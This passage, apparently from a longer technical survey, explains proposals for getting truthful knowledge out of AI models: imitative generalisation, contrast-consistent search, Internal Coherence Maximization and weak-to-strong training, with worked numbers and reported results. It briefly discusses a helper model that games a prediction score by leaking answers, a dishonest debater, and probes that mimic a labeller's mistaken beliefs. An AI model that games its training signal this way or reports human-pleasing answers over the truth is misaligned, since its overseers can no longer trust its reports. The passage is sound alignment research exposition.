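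4. People use Z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D′. Developers train a final model on their answers and use it for the rest of D′.

The computer adds up the scores, so nobody has to consider more than one example at a time. If the answers in D are independent once Z is known, then by Bayes' rule the Z with the highest score is the one a person would think most probable if she could update on all of D. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed commentary on the scheme, points out that this selects a single best Z, although Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty too. A partial remedy is to write the uncertainty into the text of Z, for instance by stating that a quantity is equally likely to have any value between 2 and 3.

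The model f is trained only to predict people's judgements, not D, so facts about the world can improve the score only by going into Z, where people can use them. Like the human simulator, the final model imitates people, but these people have Z*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. The answers of a model trained to imitate such people could draw on more knowledge than any one person has and still follow human reasoning.

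People decide how the lessons of D apply to D′, and the final model only has to answer questions drawn from the same pool as its training sample. Networks are usually good at this, but the method guarantees quality only on average. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 answers, then gives 100,000 more, and each answer has a one-in-100,000 chance of being disastrous. There is about a 90% chance that no disaster appears in training and a 63% chance that at least one appears afterwards. Christiano accepted that rare failures need a separate remedy.

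### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D′ are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky.

Suppose D contains 40 huskies and both rules give each husky's label a probability of 0.9. The log-likelihood of the labels is then 40 × ln 0.9 = −4.2 nats under either rule (a nat is the natural-log unit, about 1.44 bits), so the photographs don't favor either rule. But people who have never heard of huskies still know that breed names usually refer to the dog, not the ground. If they give the wolf-like dog rule a prior of 10⁻² and the white pixels rule a prior of 10⁻⁵, the wolf-like dog rule leads by ln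 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Z* will therefore contain the sensible rule. A labeller given a photo of a husky on grass reads the description, looks at the dog and labels it correctly. The final model learns from such labels, so its training set already includes huskies on grass.

Barnes notes that nobody would use this scheme for real dogs, since a developer could give the labellers a breed guide or let them study D themselves. The scheme is useful when no guide exists and the patterns in D are too numerous or complicated for people to work out.

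### Many small advantages

Now suppose D contains 10,000 cases in which the white-pixel rule predicts the label 0.001 nats better than the sensible rule, such as by giving the right label a probability of 90.09% instead of 90%. The advantage could be real within D, perhaps because people photograph northern breeds more often in winter.

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −4.6 | −11.5 |
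| Log-likelihood of 40 husky labels | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| Relative gain over 10,000 cases | 0 | +10.0 |
| Score | −8.8 | −5.7 |

The white-pixel rule becomes as probable as its rival after about 6,900 cases and finishes 3.1 nats ahead, or odds of about 22 to 1. The arithmetic is correct. People gave this strange rule one chance in 100,000, and there was enough evidence in the data to outweigh that. But Z* now includes an instruction to look at the ground, so the labellers will mislabel huskies on grass.

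With a better version of Z, people would look at the dog and treat snow as a weak hint. If they gave this rule a prior of 10⁻³ and it gained the same 10 nats, it would score 4.6 nats higher than the white-pixel rule. The hint would do little harm for dogs on grass. So imitative generalisation can handle a weak regularity, as long as the search finds a version of it that people think is plausible and can apply.

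A pretrained model learns a huge number of weak regularities, many of which nobody has put into words. The scheme therefore depends on whether models trained on people's actual plausibility judgements and predictions can get as much out of these regularities as pretraining does.

The less plausible people find a regularity, the more it must improve predictions to be worth adding to Z. A regularity that improves the total by 10 nats is worth adding if people give it a probability of 1 in 100, a penalty of 4.6 nats, but not if they give it 1 in 100,000, a penalty of 11.5. More data would let more regularities qualify. With a million cases, an advantage of 0.001 nats per case adds up to 1,000 nats, which only an extraordinarily small prior could outweigh. Z would then include true knowledge that looks arbitrary to people, but also the white-pixel rule, unless a sensible alternative predicts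 the data just as well.

The model of human prediction is probably the tighter constraint, because the scheme counts an advantage only if it affects people's judgements. A labeller who answers in whole percentages would say 90% under either rule. Barnes suggests having people compare pairs of answers instead, as developers do for reward models. Suppose labellers pick "husky" 90% of the time with one version of Z and 90.09% of the time with the other. After 220,000 comparisons with each version, the better one would be ahead by about 200 picks, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Confirming one such regularity with confidence might take a million or more comparisons with each version, although f could need fewer if it learned from judgements about similar cases.

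Averaging many judgements reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the labellers share. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derives five mechanisms by which an imitator can do better than the people it imitates, and one of them is averaging out noise. People give different answers to the same question, so a model that consistently gives the average can beat a typical person. If errors of about 0.05 nats in comparing two hypotheses are independent across 10,000 cases, most of them cancel and the total is only about 5 nats. But a shared bias of 0.001 nats per case adds up to 10 nats, as much as the white-pixel rule's whole advantage. A small consistent error in f would have the same effect.

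People may be unable to apply some knowledge at all. Barnes expects explaining how to recognise breeds to be much harder than teaching somebody with examples, and doubts that looking for describable features can compete with unconscious pattern recognition. Christiano similarly criticised his own basic version, because he thought its forecasts would be worse than those of a person who had practised on D for years.

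### What form the background material could take

Going further requires a much larger Z. Christiano came to expect that Z would have to be about as large as the parameters of an ordinary network trained on D, because those parameters already condense the data and Z has to compete with them. A person reading one number a second would need more than 3,000 years to read 100 billion parameters.

Text is the obvious form for Z, because people can read it. Labellers could use amplification or debate to find the passages that matter for a given question, so they wouldn't have to read the rest. But text is hard to optimise, because developers can't calculate the effect of changing a sentence as directly as they can calculate how a small change in each of a network's parameters would affect the loss. Barnes and Christiano both suggest letting people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate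 their proposals, so that the search is limited to hypotheses a person might write.

A bigger problem for Barnes is that language may be too inefficient to convey some knowledge. Everything a vision model knows about images would fill an extremely long text. Diagrams could at least help people learn about dogs, since human sight is so good, but it's much less clear what would help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

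In 2020 Christiano hoped to avoid writing out the text by having another model, M_z, represent it implicitly and produce any part on request. He thought that returning the word at a given position in a text trillions of words long would probably be too hard for M_z. He preferred a tree, in which M_z explains a complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, and those in terms of simpler ones still, until a person can understand the pieces. With ten branches at each step, twelve steps would reach a trillion pieces, but a labeller with one question might need to follow only a few paths.

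That makes it easier to use Z than to judge it. A labeller can recognise a husky without reading the entries on other breeds, but to estimate how plausible Z is, she has to consider everything in it. About a year later Christiano wrote that he had mostly moved away from this approach. He now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, and that a separate model that outputs all its knowledge would not be enough.

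Barnes describes a version that begins with that network. Z consists of its parameters and a set of annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Developers adjust the parameters and annotations together, so that people find the combination plausible and can use it to predict D. Some of the computation therefore stays in the network. A blind labeller working from text would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel, but with an annotated network she could check whether the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat had fired.

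But the annotations could be wrong. If a circuit that detects snow is annotated "husky", it predicts D just as well as a real husky detector, so the mismatch has to lower Prior(Z). A person who saw that the "husky" output depended on snow and not on ears, tail or coat could reject the annotation as implausible. This works only if people can follow the computation, and Barnes says it isn't clear what kind of annotations would let them understand a network well enough to judge it or to use everything it has learned.

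This version resembles microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study it with interpretability tools and let people use what they learn without running the network directly. Imitative generalisation would search for an understandable object from the start instead of extracting one after training. Both approaches work only if such an object exists. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether the scheme ends up as a version of microscope AI, and there seems to be little difference if Z has to contain the network's parameters.

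### Judging a million statements at once

Even if people could understand every part of Z, they would still have to judge it as a whole. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed this problem in an April 2022 post, *Learning the smooth prior*, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out in detail.

Suppose people access Z through a model that can output statements A₁ to A_N. The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that all of them are true:

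Prior(Z) = P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A_N)

One false statement makes this zero. The result also depends heavily on how the statements are related. If each of a thousand statements is 99% likely, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, when they are independent, but 0.99 when they all restate one claim. That is a difference of about 10 nats in log probability, which would be enough to reverse the original result in the husky example.

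A person can think through the relations among only a few statements at a time, so Irving looked for an assumption that would let many small judgements determine the large one. Perhaps each statement depends directly on only a few others and, once those are known, is independent of the rest. People could then judge small groups of statements, and a computer could combine their judgements.

Irving's own counterexample comes from generative models of text. Many of them turn points in an internal space, the latent space, into sentences, and nearby points usually give similar sentences. Suppose one point produces "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and another produces "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Small steps from the first point towards the second might change "large" to "big", then change how the dog resembles a wolf, and reach tomatoes much later. Each sentence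 is strongly related to a great many others nearby, so knowing a few neighbours doesn't make the rest irrelevant to it. The relation also fades gradually, which is the smoothness in the post's title, so there is no natural place to divide the sentences into separate groups.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues had already produced sequences like this with a much older model. Their intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and often stayed on topic. But in one sequence "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". If a model can output both as plain statements of fact, Prior(Z) is zero. Attaching a probability to each statement would avoid that but make the probability of the whole collection harder to define.

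Irving then considered a looser assumption, that the probability of the whole can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of up to n statements, for some fixed n. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. Here is a case of that kind. Consider three statements about one roll:

- The result is 1 or 2.
- The result is 1 or 3.
- The result is 1 or 4.

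Suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die and makes three statements: "The result is 1 or 2", "The result is 1 or 3" and "The result is 1 or 4". Each is true with probability 1/2, any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4, when the roll is 1. If the last statement were "The result is 2 or 3" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs would stay the same, but all three could never be true together.

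Larger groups don't remove the problem. If someone tosses ten fair coins, we can make ten statements that a particular coin landed heads, one for each coin, and an eleventh that the number of heads is even. Any ten of these statements are all true with probability 1/1,024, and so are all eleven. If we change "even" to "odd", any ten are still all true with probability 1/1,024, but all eleven can't be true. A person who examined every group of ten would not notice the difference.

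The search only needs to compare versions of Z, and Christiano and Barnes both suggest asking people whether a change makes Z more or less plausible. But the effect of adding a statement still depends on everything already in Z. For example, the statement that the number of heads is even has a probability of 1/2 given any nine of the ten coins, but is certain given all ten.

Real background material may contain few dependencies as awkward as these. But searching for high-scoring versions of Z makes them more worrying, because a version can score highly just because people have overestimated its probability. In a debate about Z, a dishonest debater could also cite correct probabilities for small groups to support a false claim about the whole. Shah therefore wanted a way to block arguments that use the n-way assumption where it doesn't hold. Irving wanted to know how the assumption fails,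 so that developers could allow a margin of safety.

In a reply to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving argued that this kind of simplification is probably unavoidable if part of what a model has to communicate is statistical. He thought it could still be safe if the gap between the simplified probabilities and what the model sees is smaller than the safety margins. Otherwise, developers would need something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. This second option requires much of what imitative generalisation was supposed to provide.

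### A helper for Klingon

Christiano's sketch for Klingon replaces the written Z with a helper model that explains phrases. Developers train the helper alongside the main model. They give an English speaker phrases from the Klingon text, ask her to predict the next word using the helper's explanations, and adjust the helper to improve her predictions. She then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and developers use her judgements to train a translator by reinforcement learning.

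This deals with the difficulty that made debate fail on "qapla". In the earlier example, "minor success" had a surplus of 400 among the 10,000 phrases, each worth a factor of 1.05. If the labeller's predictions reflect those small differences, explaining the word as "minor success" improves the total score by

400 × ln 1.05 ≈ 19.5 nats

or about 300 million to 1. Neither the labeller nor the helper has to list the phrases. She also doesn't have to know what the other words in a phrase mean beforehand, because the training selects explanations for all of them together. When a word has no English equivalent, the helper can describe what it means.

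However, a helper can improve her predictions without explaining anything. It could just give her the next word, such as the Klingon for "pineapple", or pass on the main model's guess if it can't see the answer in advance. Suppose a good explanation lets her give the right word a probability of 1%, while the main model gives it 20%. Passing on the guess then scores 3 nats per word better than explaining, or 30,000 nats over 10,000 words. But a helper that only passes on guesses won't help her when she later has to choose between "great success" and "minor success".

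People could forbid the helper to name the next word, but a hint can look like an explanation. If the text is a list of fruit, the helper might describe it as being about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza, which would point to the right word but misrepresent the text. Christiano acknowledged that the scheme relies on the right prior over helpers, without which the helper could just be another copy of the Klingon model. He had no credible way to represent such a prior for complex programs.

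Christiano was somewhat more hopeful about translation than about the general problem. A crude prior might be enough there, because people can insist that the helper mostly explain what terms mean, even if they have no views on which meanings are likely. A fixed dictionary would enforce this more strictly, because its entry for "qapla" would have to serve all 10,000 phrases and so couldn't hint at the next word in each one. But he objected that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, and a person translating Spanish with only a dictionary does it badly. A helper that adapts its explanations to each phrase can convey more of that knowledge, but it can also give away the next word more easily.

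Neither Barnes's post nor *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports an experiment with the scheme. Barnes calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In an interview on AXRP, she said she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although they could describe completely impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing.

Developers could test the method with a human language in place of Klingon, choosing one that the model reads well and the labellers don't know. They could train a helper on next-word predictions, then ask bilingual speakers to grade the translations that the labellers approve. If the labellers got much better at predicting words but no better at choosing translations, the helper would probably be giving them the answers to the prediction task. Good translations would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the method works for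 knowledge no person has. People who speak both languages have probably already explained much of one in the other somewhere in the pretraining text.

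## The case for doing without human labels

Amplification, debate and imitative generalisation all try to improve people's judgements. Other researchers would do without those judgements. If labels are limited by what the labeller can judge, a developer could instead look for the model's own representation of what is true and recognise it by its consistency. Someone who thinks that cats are mammals also rejects the claim that they aren't, and the model's representation should follow the same rule. Checking this doesn't require knowing whether cats are mammals, so the method might also work on questions that nobody can answer.

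### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question they wrote a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations on both. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that a statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, the loss on one question is

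[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the reading that was more accurate on the test answers, though they also described a way to determine, in principle, which group is true without labels.

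Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each model chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 82%. A method that reads what a model knows, regardless of what it outputs, should behave like this. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the added questions may have confused it rather than misled it.

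A much cruder method did nearly as well. Burns and colleagues took the difference in activations within each pair, found the direction along which these differences varied most (their first principal component), and used it as the probe. It scored 70.1% without the consistency rule. They concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it stands out in the activations. The result also suggests that CCS may work only when no other feature stands out more.

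### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot identify truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, written as 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. They also proved that, with a small correction to the loss, any probe has a counterpart with the same loss and any other set of answers.

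These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. So Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment in which they asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The principal-component method sorted the prompts by the random word, and so did CCS in many runs.

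The "Banana" test was artificial, but real data does contain opinions. When the prompts included the random verdict of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her verdict instead of the tone of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt only showed Alice answering other questions, and she got the ones about companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then answered as she would about companies and correctly about everything else, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate. Those CCS probes look a lot like human simulators, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that they may have picked up something simpler than Alice's beliefs.

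Levinstein and Herrmann had published a similar critique earlier in 2023. They found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee finding the truth, according to Farquhar and colleagues.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix that groups similar pairs and subtracts each group's own average. In the film example, this would ideally separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts and remove the difference between them. The fix made no appreciable difference in a later test where the prompt included a distracting opinion.

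### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let the model produce the labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes unlabelled examples and searches for a set of labels D that a pretrained model finds coherent. The score is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum is called mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the algorithm hides the label yᵢ, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model recognises. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

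Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives each sensible label a probability of 0.9. With α = 50, the sensible labels score 50 × 4 × ln 0.9 = −21.1. Now suppose all four claims are labeled true, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 because a run of identical labels is easy to continue. These useless labels score −10.3, minus 4 for the contradictions (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice), for a total of −14.3, which is higher than the sensible labels' score.

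Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions. Their search therefore repairs them as it goes:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
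4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues.
5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at first and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Once the search ends, a developer can fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt.

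### How well the model's own labels work

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. In GSM8K verification the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems, and in TruthfulQA it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The last task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the rest. These are the accuracies with labels from different sources:

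| Task | Benchmark's labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person per example) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not reported |

ICM scored within about a point of training on correct labels wherever correct labels were available. On Alpaca, the test answers are majority votes among four people, so ICM's lead shows only that it predicted the majority vote better than training on labels from one person each did. Part of that lead could come from avoiding the noise in one person's judgement.

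The blog task is the most relevant to latent knowledge, because people are bad at it. Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%. So a model can contain knowledge its labellers lack, and a developer can extract it without their help. Researchers could check these results only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

In another test, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on ICM's labels still did substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway, and training on them won't correct the model.

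### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies by whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

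The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good. The scores came from another of Anthropic's production reward models, so similar averages don't establish that the two assistants were equally truthful.

Direct tests of the reward models were less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 examples each, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. ICM was ahead by 6% when the human-trained model had only 512 labels. This makes ICM attractive where good labels are scarce, but people who know the answers can still teach a model things that ICM doesn't find.

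Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM did no better than guessing. They supposed that someone prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. They concluded that ICM can elicit only concepts that are already salient to the model. This example is a little unfair, because no method could guess an arbitrary taste from that question. A more worrying case for latent knowledge is one where the question names the right concept but a different concept is more salient.

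### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had trouble reproducing the results, even though they ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On the blog task, they rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but a developer with no correct labels can't tell where the peak is. One of Wen's co-authors had independently replicated the original findings with different code and another model, so the results may be real but fragile.

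Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of prompting with several correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels. TruthfulQA was harder, but ICM may have had an unintended advantage there, because its consistency rule grouped answers that were all true or all false. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal that the others in its group were false too.

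These benchmarks seem to require little more than getting the model to attend to the task, so ICM's scores are weaker evidence of deep elicitation. Fine-tuning on over ten times as many correct labels also raised scores by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that scale.

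### When a wrong concept is more salient

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised methods, including CCS and several other probes, on data in which truth is not the most salient concept. It replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which feeds the model's answers back into its prompt as examples. Bootstrapping takes less compute than ICM, and earlier work had found that its labels were about as accurate.

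In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. When the prompt included a statement that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

ICM's score suggests that it would be vulnerable to the professor too. Suppose there are 1,000 such problems, and the model can predict the professor's choice with 99% confidence but the correct solution with only 80%. The professor's labels then have a mutual predictability of 1,000 × ln 0.99 ≈ −10, compared with −223 for the correct labels. Neither set contains a contradiction, because the professor always picks exactly one solution. The search should therefore prefer the professor's labels. A labeller-predictor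 has the same advantage under ordinary training, but here no labeller is involved.

Canavan and colleagues also used politicians' statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one kind of ensemble (a weighted combination of many probes) gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. For online comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the probes' answers matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for explicit content. Bootstrapping passed this test, though it had failed the one on politics.

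The methods face other difficulties besides salience. Canavan and colleagues trained them on sequences of computer commands that were all or nearly all safe, as real ones would be, and then tested whether they ranked malicious sequences as more suspicious than safe ones. Guessing would get 50% of these comparisons right. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% with the larger of two models, but no other method exceeded 75%. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the mathematics. Ensembles sometimes helped, as did probes that combined the CCS loss with labels on easy questions, but neither helped reliably.

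ICM has not been tested directly against a more salient wrong concept here, but the closest substitute is unreliable, and ICM's score gives no reason to expect better.

### Translation without matched texts

The Klingon problem also asks for answers without labels, and there is a theory of when this is possible. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, developed it with sperm whales in mind. They define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both languages, would give. They then make two main assumptions:

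- The mermaid's way of translating belongs to a known family of candidate translators, each of which gives different texts different translations.
- The developer has a prior ρ, which measures how plausible each English text is as a translation and never gives a correct one a probability of zero. A language model prompted with some facts about whales might supply it.

Given source texts x₁ to x_m, the method picks the translator f that makes the translations most plausible overall, by maximising Σ log ρ(f(xᵢ)).

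Goldwasser and colleagues give a small example of translating without matched pairs of sentences, using Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* probably means "sharks". The word that shares another sentence with *siarc* is then probably "salmon", and the one after that "herring".

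They generalise this to random networks of facts. Suppose English has n things to talk about, the other language has r of them, each thing takes part in about d facts, and α measures how far the two languages agree on the facts. With high probability the error is at most on the order of

(log n) / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

More text shrinks the second term but not the first. If salmon and herring ate the same animals and the same animals ate them, no amount of text would show which word meant which fish. Richer languages leave fewer such ambiguities, so they need less agreement.

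A second model assumes nothing about grammar. Some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language, so a wrong translator will eventually translate a sensible text into nonsense. Suppose a random tenth of all texts are nonsense and the source language has 100 million possible texts. If the translator takes 10,000 bits to describe, 6.25 million sample texts guarantee an error of at most about 7%, with 99% probability. At 150,000 bits, the guarantee is worthless. So two unmatched bodies of text are enough when they share enough common ground and the translator is simple compared with the language. Finding the translator may still take an impractical amount of computation. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory only on small artificial languages.

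They do not apply the theory to a model's internal state, but a direct translator has a similar task. A human simulator's reports would all sound plausible, so the prior wouldn't rule it out. The requirement that different inputs get different translations might rule it out, but a reporter could meet that requirement by varying some irrelevant detail, just as it could with the penalties proposed for the ELK prize.

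The prior could also count against surprising truths. The theory offers some protection, since a translator can't make one odd sentence more ordinary without changing every other sentence that uses the same words. This protection is weaker when all of the knowledge seems implausible to people. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that two beings could converse through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural.

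### Choosing among consistent concepts

Better consistency checks may not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent people's beliefs, and a sensible person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. A labeller's beliefs could therefore pass every logical test that a developer thinks of.

Burns had hoped that only a few features would pass, so that a developer could list them and identify the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think far more would pass, because a model predicts internet text better if it tracks what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A few labels can easily expose Alice's mistakes about companies, but they can't distinguish a feature that tracks the best human opinion from one that tracks the truth, because the two agree on everything the labellers know.

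Wen and colleagues still expect people to write the principles that a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended. For their assistant, the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" specified which concept to use. But when Canavan and colleagues asked for factual correctness, most methods returned political leaning instead. They noticed because each statement already had an accuracy label. A developer using these methods on questions that nobody can answer would have no such labels.

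## Evidence on whether weak labels recover a strong model's knowledge

Researchers can't measure how well people supervise a model on questions that people can't answer. Since 2023, many have instead studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small language model takes the place of people and labels training data for a larger one, and the test questions have known answers. If the larger model ends up more accurate than the smaller one, it has probably drawn on something it learned in pretraining, although averaging out the smaller model's scattered errors can also help.

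### Performance gap recovered

Each experiment compares three accuracies on the same test. The weak accuracy is that of the small model, which researchers usually fine-tune on correct labels first. The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The weak-to-strong accuracy is what the large model reaches after training on the small model's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

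PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels and 75% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels. PGR is then 15/30, so training on the supervisor's labels recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

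A student can reach the same 75% accuracy in different ways. Out of 100 questions, it might keep the supervisor's 60 right answers and correct 15 of its 40 mistakes, or correct 25 mistakes and get 10 of the 60 wrong. PGR is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 64%, the gap is four points, so a single point of student accuracy would change PGR by 0.25.

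### The original study

Collin Burns, who had led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), ran the first large set of these experiments with colleagues at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. With this plain method they found:

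| Task | What the model predicts | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes or no, on subjects such as science, ethics and reading comprehension | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

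Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On the language benchmarks, larger students recovered more of the gap, as optimists would expect if larger models know more. But on chess, larger students of the same supervisor recovered less. Fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors even made some students perform worse than they had without any fine-tuning.

The reward-modelling result is the most worrying for developers because they use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgements would probably work poorly for superhuman models. But the low figure may slightly understate what the student knew, because the "correct" answers were the choices of particular people, and a model can know which reply is more accurate without knowing those people's tastes.

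Two changes improved the reward models. Training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best point as well brought PGR to about 30–40%, but finding that point required correct answers. When the gap between the student and its supervisor was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every label once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains this theoretically as the student fitting the supervisor's errors when trained too long. Its bounds require a supervisor that is accurate and whose confidence matches how often it is right.

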